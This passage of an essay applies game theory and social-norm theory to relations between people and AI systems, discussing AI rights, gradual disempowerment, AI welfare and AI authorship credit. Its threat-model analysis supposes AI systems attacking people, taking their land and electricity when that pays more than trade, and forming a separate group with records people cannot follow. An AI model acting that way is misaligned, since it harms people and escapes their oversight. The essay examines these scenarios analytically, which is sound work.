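| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect. In the table, such a right gives neither side anything to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages.

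If trade is worth $g$ to each side while peace lasts, peace pays $3 + g$. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner as long as $g$ is at least 2. But attacking is still the better response to an attack, so each side also has to trust the other. If it expects peace with probability $p$, keeping the peace is better when

$$p(3+g) > 5p + (1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{g-1}.$$

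Each side must think peace more likely than not when $g$ is 3, but a one-in-four chance of peace is enough when $g$ is 5. The choice now resembles the one between shared fences and garden fences, where a good outcome is stable but suspicion can prevent it. This helps explain why Salib and Goldstein emphasize small transactions over a long period. Neither side risks much in any one transaction, and each gets evidence about the other.

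The proposal is weakest where people have little to sell. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because an hour spent on one task is unavailable for another. That makes $g$ positive, but not necessarily large enough to make trading more profitable than taking people's resources. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 a day to an AI system, but the land and electricity that support the person would be worth 15. The system would gain at most 10 by trading and 15 by taking the land and electricity.

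AI systems would also have reason to doubt that their new rights would last, because human courts would enforce them and a human legislature could repeal them. An AI system that expected to lose its property after the next election would have little reason to cooperate today. Constitutional protection might help, as might gradually giving AI systems property that people would find costly to confiscate.

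It isn't clear that current systems want anything they could buy, either. The models in the pricing experiments pursued profits because they were instructed to, and the money was not theirs. If a company collected whatever its model earned, the model's right to property would mostly benefit the company. Salib and Goldstein are writing about future systems that pursue their own goals, so this is an objection to adopting their proposal now, not to their argument. They base the proposal on human safety rather than AI welfare, so an AI system could get rights under it without having any welfare.

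### Institutions that no longer need people

Giving AI systems property could make another danger worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system attacking them. Employers need workers, companies need customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. These needs give institutions a reason to treat people well. That reason weakens as AI systems take over the work, even though each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it.

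In Ellickson's terms, people would start as members with informal power and slowly become outsiders. They might keep every legal right they have today, but a worker nobody needs gains no leverage by threatening to resign, and a customer with no income can't take his business elsewhere.

Countries that live on oil are a rough comparison for a state run largely by AI systems. Their governments need less tax from citizens, and many give citizens little say. Norway has stayed democratic and saves much of its oil money for the public, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, so its example is encouraging only for countries that put strong institutions in place first. Oil states also still need people to do most of the governing, which a state run largely by AI systems would not.

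*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. The objection is good because losing influence takes time and people would notice it. Those who lost their jobs could vote for heavy taxes on AI companies or obstruct data centres, and workers in industries that still needed them could strike. A gradual scenario therefore needs a reason why people would do none of this.

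Kulveit and colleagues don't claim the outcome is inevitable, and they call for regulation and international coordination to prevent it. Their argument is strongest if people lose their influence before they agree on what to do. It would be much weaker if AI also made it easier for citizens to organize, check official claims and understand what institutions were doing. They and Hanson disagree mainly about whether legal rights survive once their holders have nothing else to offer. Children and pensioners keep such rights today, but they live among voters who love them or expect to become pensioners themselves.

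### If AI systems have welfare

A group's norms could harm AI systems only if things can go well or badly for those systems. Some philosophers think this requires conscious experience, such as pain or pleasure. Others think having desires that the world can satisfy or frustrate might be enough. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues compared AI systems with several scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility of AI welfare in the near future.

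If a spinner in Wildberg complained, the complaint was good evidence that she was unhappy. A model's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, because it learned to talk about feelings from human descriptions of human feelings, and its developer may then have trained it to affirm or deny having them.

Suppose that shutting agents down after each task saves people a total of 100. It affects 10,000 copies, and each would lose 1 if it had welfare. With probability $c$ that they do, the expected loss is $10{,}000c$, which exceeds the saving when

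$$10{,}000c > 100, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > 1\%.$$

Someone who thinks AI welfare very unlikely might still want to change this norm, but this depends on counting 10,000 identical copies as 10,000 individuals. If they count as one, the most anyone could lose is 1, and the norm is fine. Philosophers disagree about how to count identical copies, a question that didn't arise with ranchers.

Counting every copy of an AI system would also make the group's total welfare easy to manipulate. A company that disliked a norm could create a million copies that did badly under it, and a different norm would then maximize total welfare. Human members would have good reason not to let anyone manufacture new members. They could still protect AI systems from gratuitous harm without counting each one's welfare equally in the total.

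If AI systems have welfare, excluding them leaves them with almost none of the protections that other outsiders have, because they can't retaliate, trade or sue, just like people not yet born. Anthropic has taken a small step by letting some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare. If they don't, this does little harm. Giving them full legal rights would do much more, because people would give up resources and control without benefiting anyone.

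### Who gets credit for a proof?

Mathematicians are already deciding whether AI systems can belong to their group in one respect, as authors. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers with the company's name.

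Mathematicians reward one another largely with esteem, and they use credit to judge whom to admire. The prospect of credit encourages people to work on hard problems and publish what they find. A model doesn't need this encouragement, because its developer decides what it works on. Refusing a model credit therefore does little harm, at least through its effect on the model's own work.

Readers also use authorship to learn whom to ask about a proof and whom to blame if it fails. A mathematician who publishes a bad argument may have to defend it in a seminar, and colleagues will read his next paper more sceptically. A model can answer questions too, but its developer may have replaced it by the time anyone finds the error. OpenAI's practice fits this purpose better than Anthropic's, since a company's reputation can still suffer a year later. Neither practice shows readers whether any person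 understands the proof, so mathematicians would still need a norm about disclosure.

The Leiden rule is harder to defend if people take credit for work they didn't do. Mathematicians could record what the person did and what the model did without making the model an author, much as whalers around the Galápagos split a whale between two crews. Such a record would also protect younger mathematicians, who may otherwise struggle to show which ideas were their own.

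Guild masters excluded women who could weave well, and a sceptic may suspect that mathematicians deny AI systems credit to protect themselves in the same way. One could test this with an AI system that kept its identity for years, defended its proofs and lost standing when they failed. If mathematicians still denied it credit, concerns about incentives and accountability wouldn't explain much of their refusal. For now those concerns are strong reasons, and human mathematicians and the owners of AI companies have the most to gain or lose from the dispute.

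### Three arrangements

The table sorts the possibilities by who can do what to whom, not by whom the norms favour.

| Arrangement | What would mark it |
|---|---|
| **Mutual membership** | People and AI systems can each refuse to deal with the other at some cost to it, learn how it has behaved, expect to meet it again and rely on basic legal protection |
| **One-sided membership** | Only one side can do these things, and the other depends on its goodwill |
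| **Separate groups** | Each side can do these things among its own kind, but has few lasting ties to the other |

People and AI systems could be insiders to each other only if the AI systems had lasting identities and interests of their own, and people still had something to offer them. A person cheated by one system could then warn others, who would stop dealing with it. A system that a company had mistreated could take its work elsewhere. If AI systems have no welfare, they could help enforce the group's norms but could never be full members of the group.

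Present arrangements are closest to **one-sided membership**, with people as the members and AI systems as their property. This description overstates the position of most people, who have far less influence over AI systems than the companies that build them. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear would reverse these roles. An early sign would be that people still had votes and property, but their refusal to work, buy or cooperate no longer changed anything.

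AI systems could form a separate group if they dealt mostly with one another, kept records that people couldn't follow and punished systems that broke the group's rules. In-group policing might still keep people safe, but only while people could withhold something of value to those systems or retaliate against the whole group.
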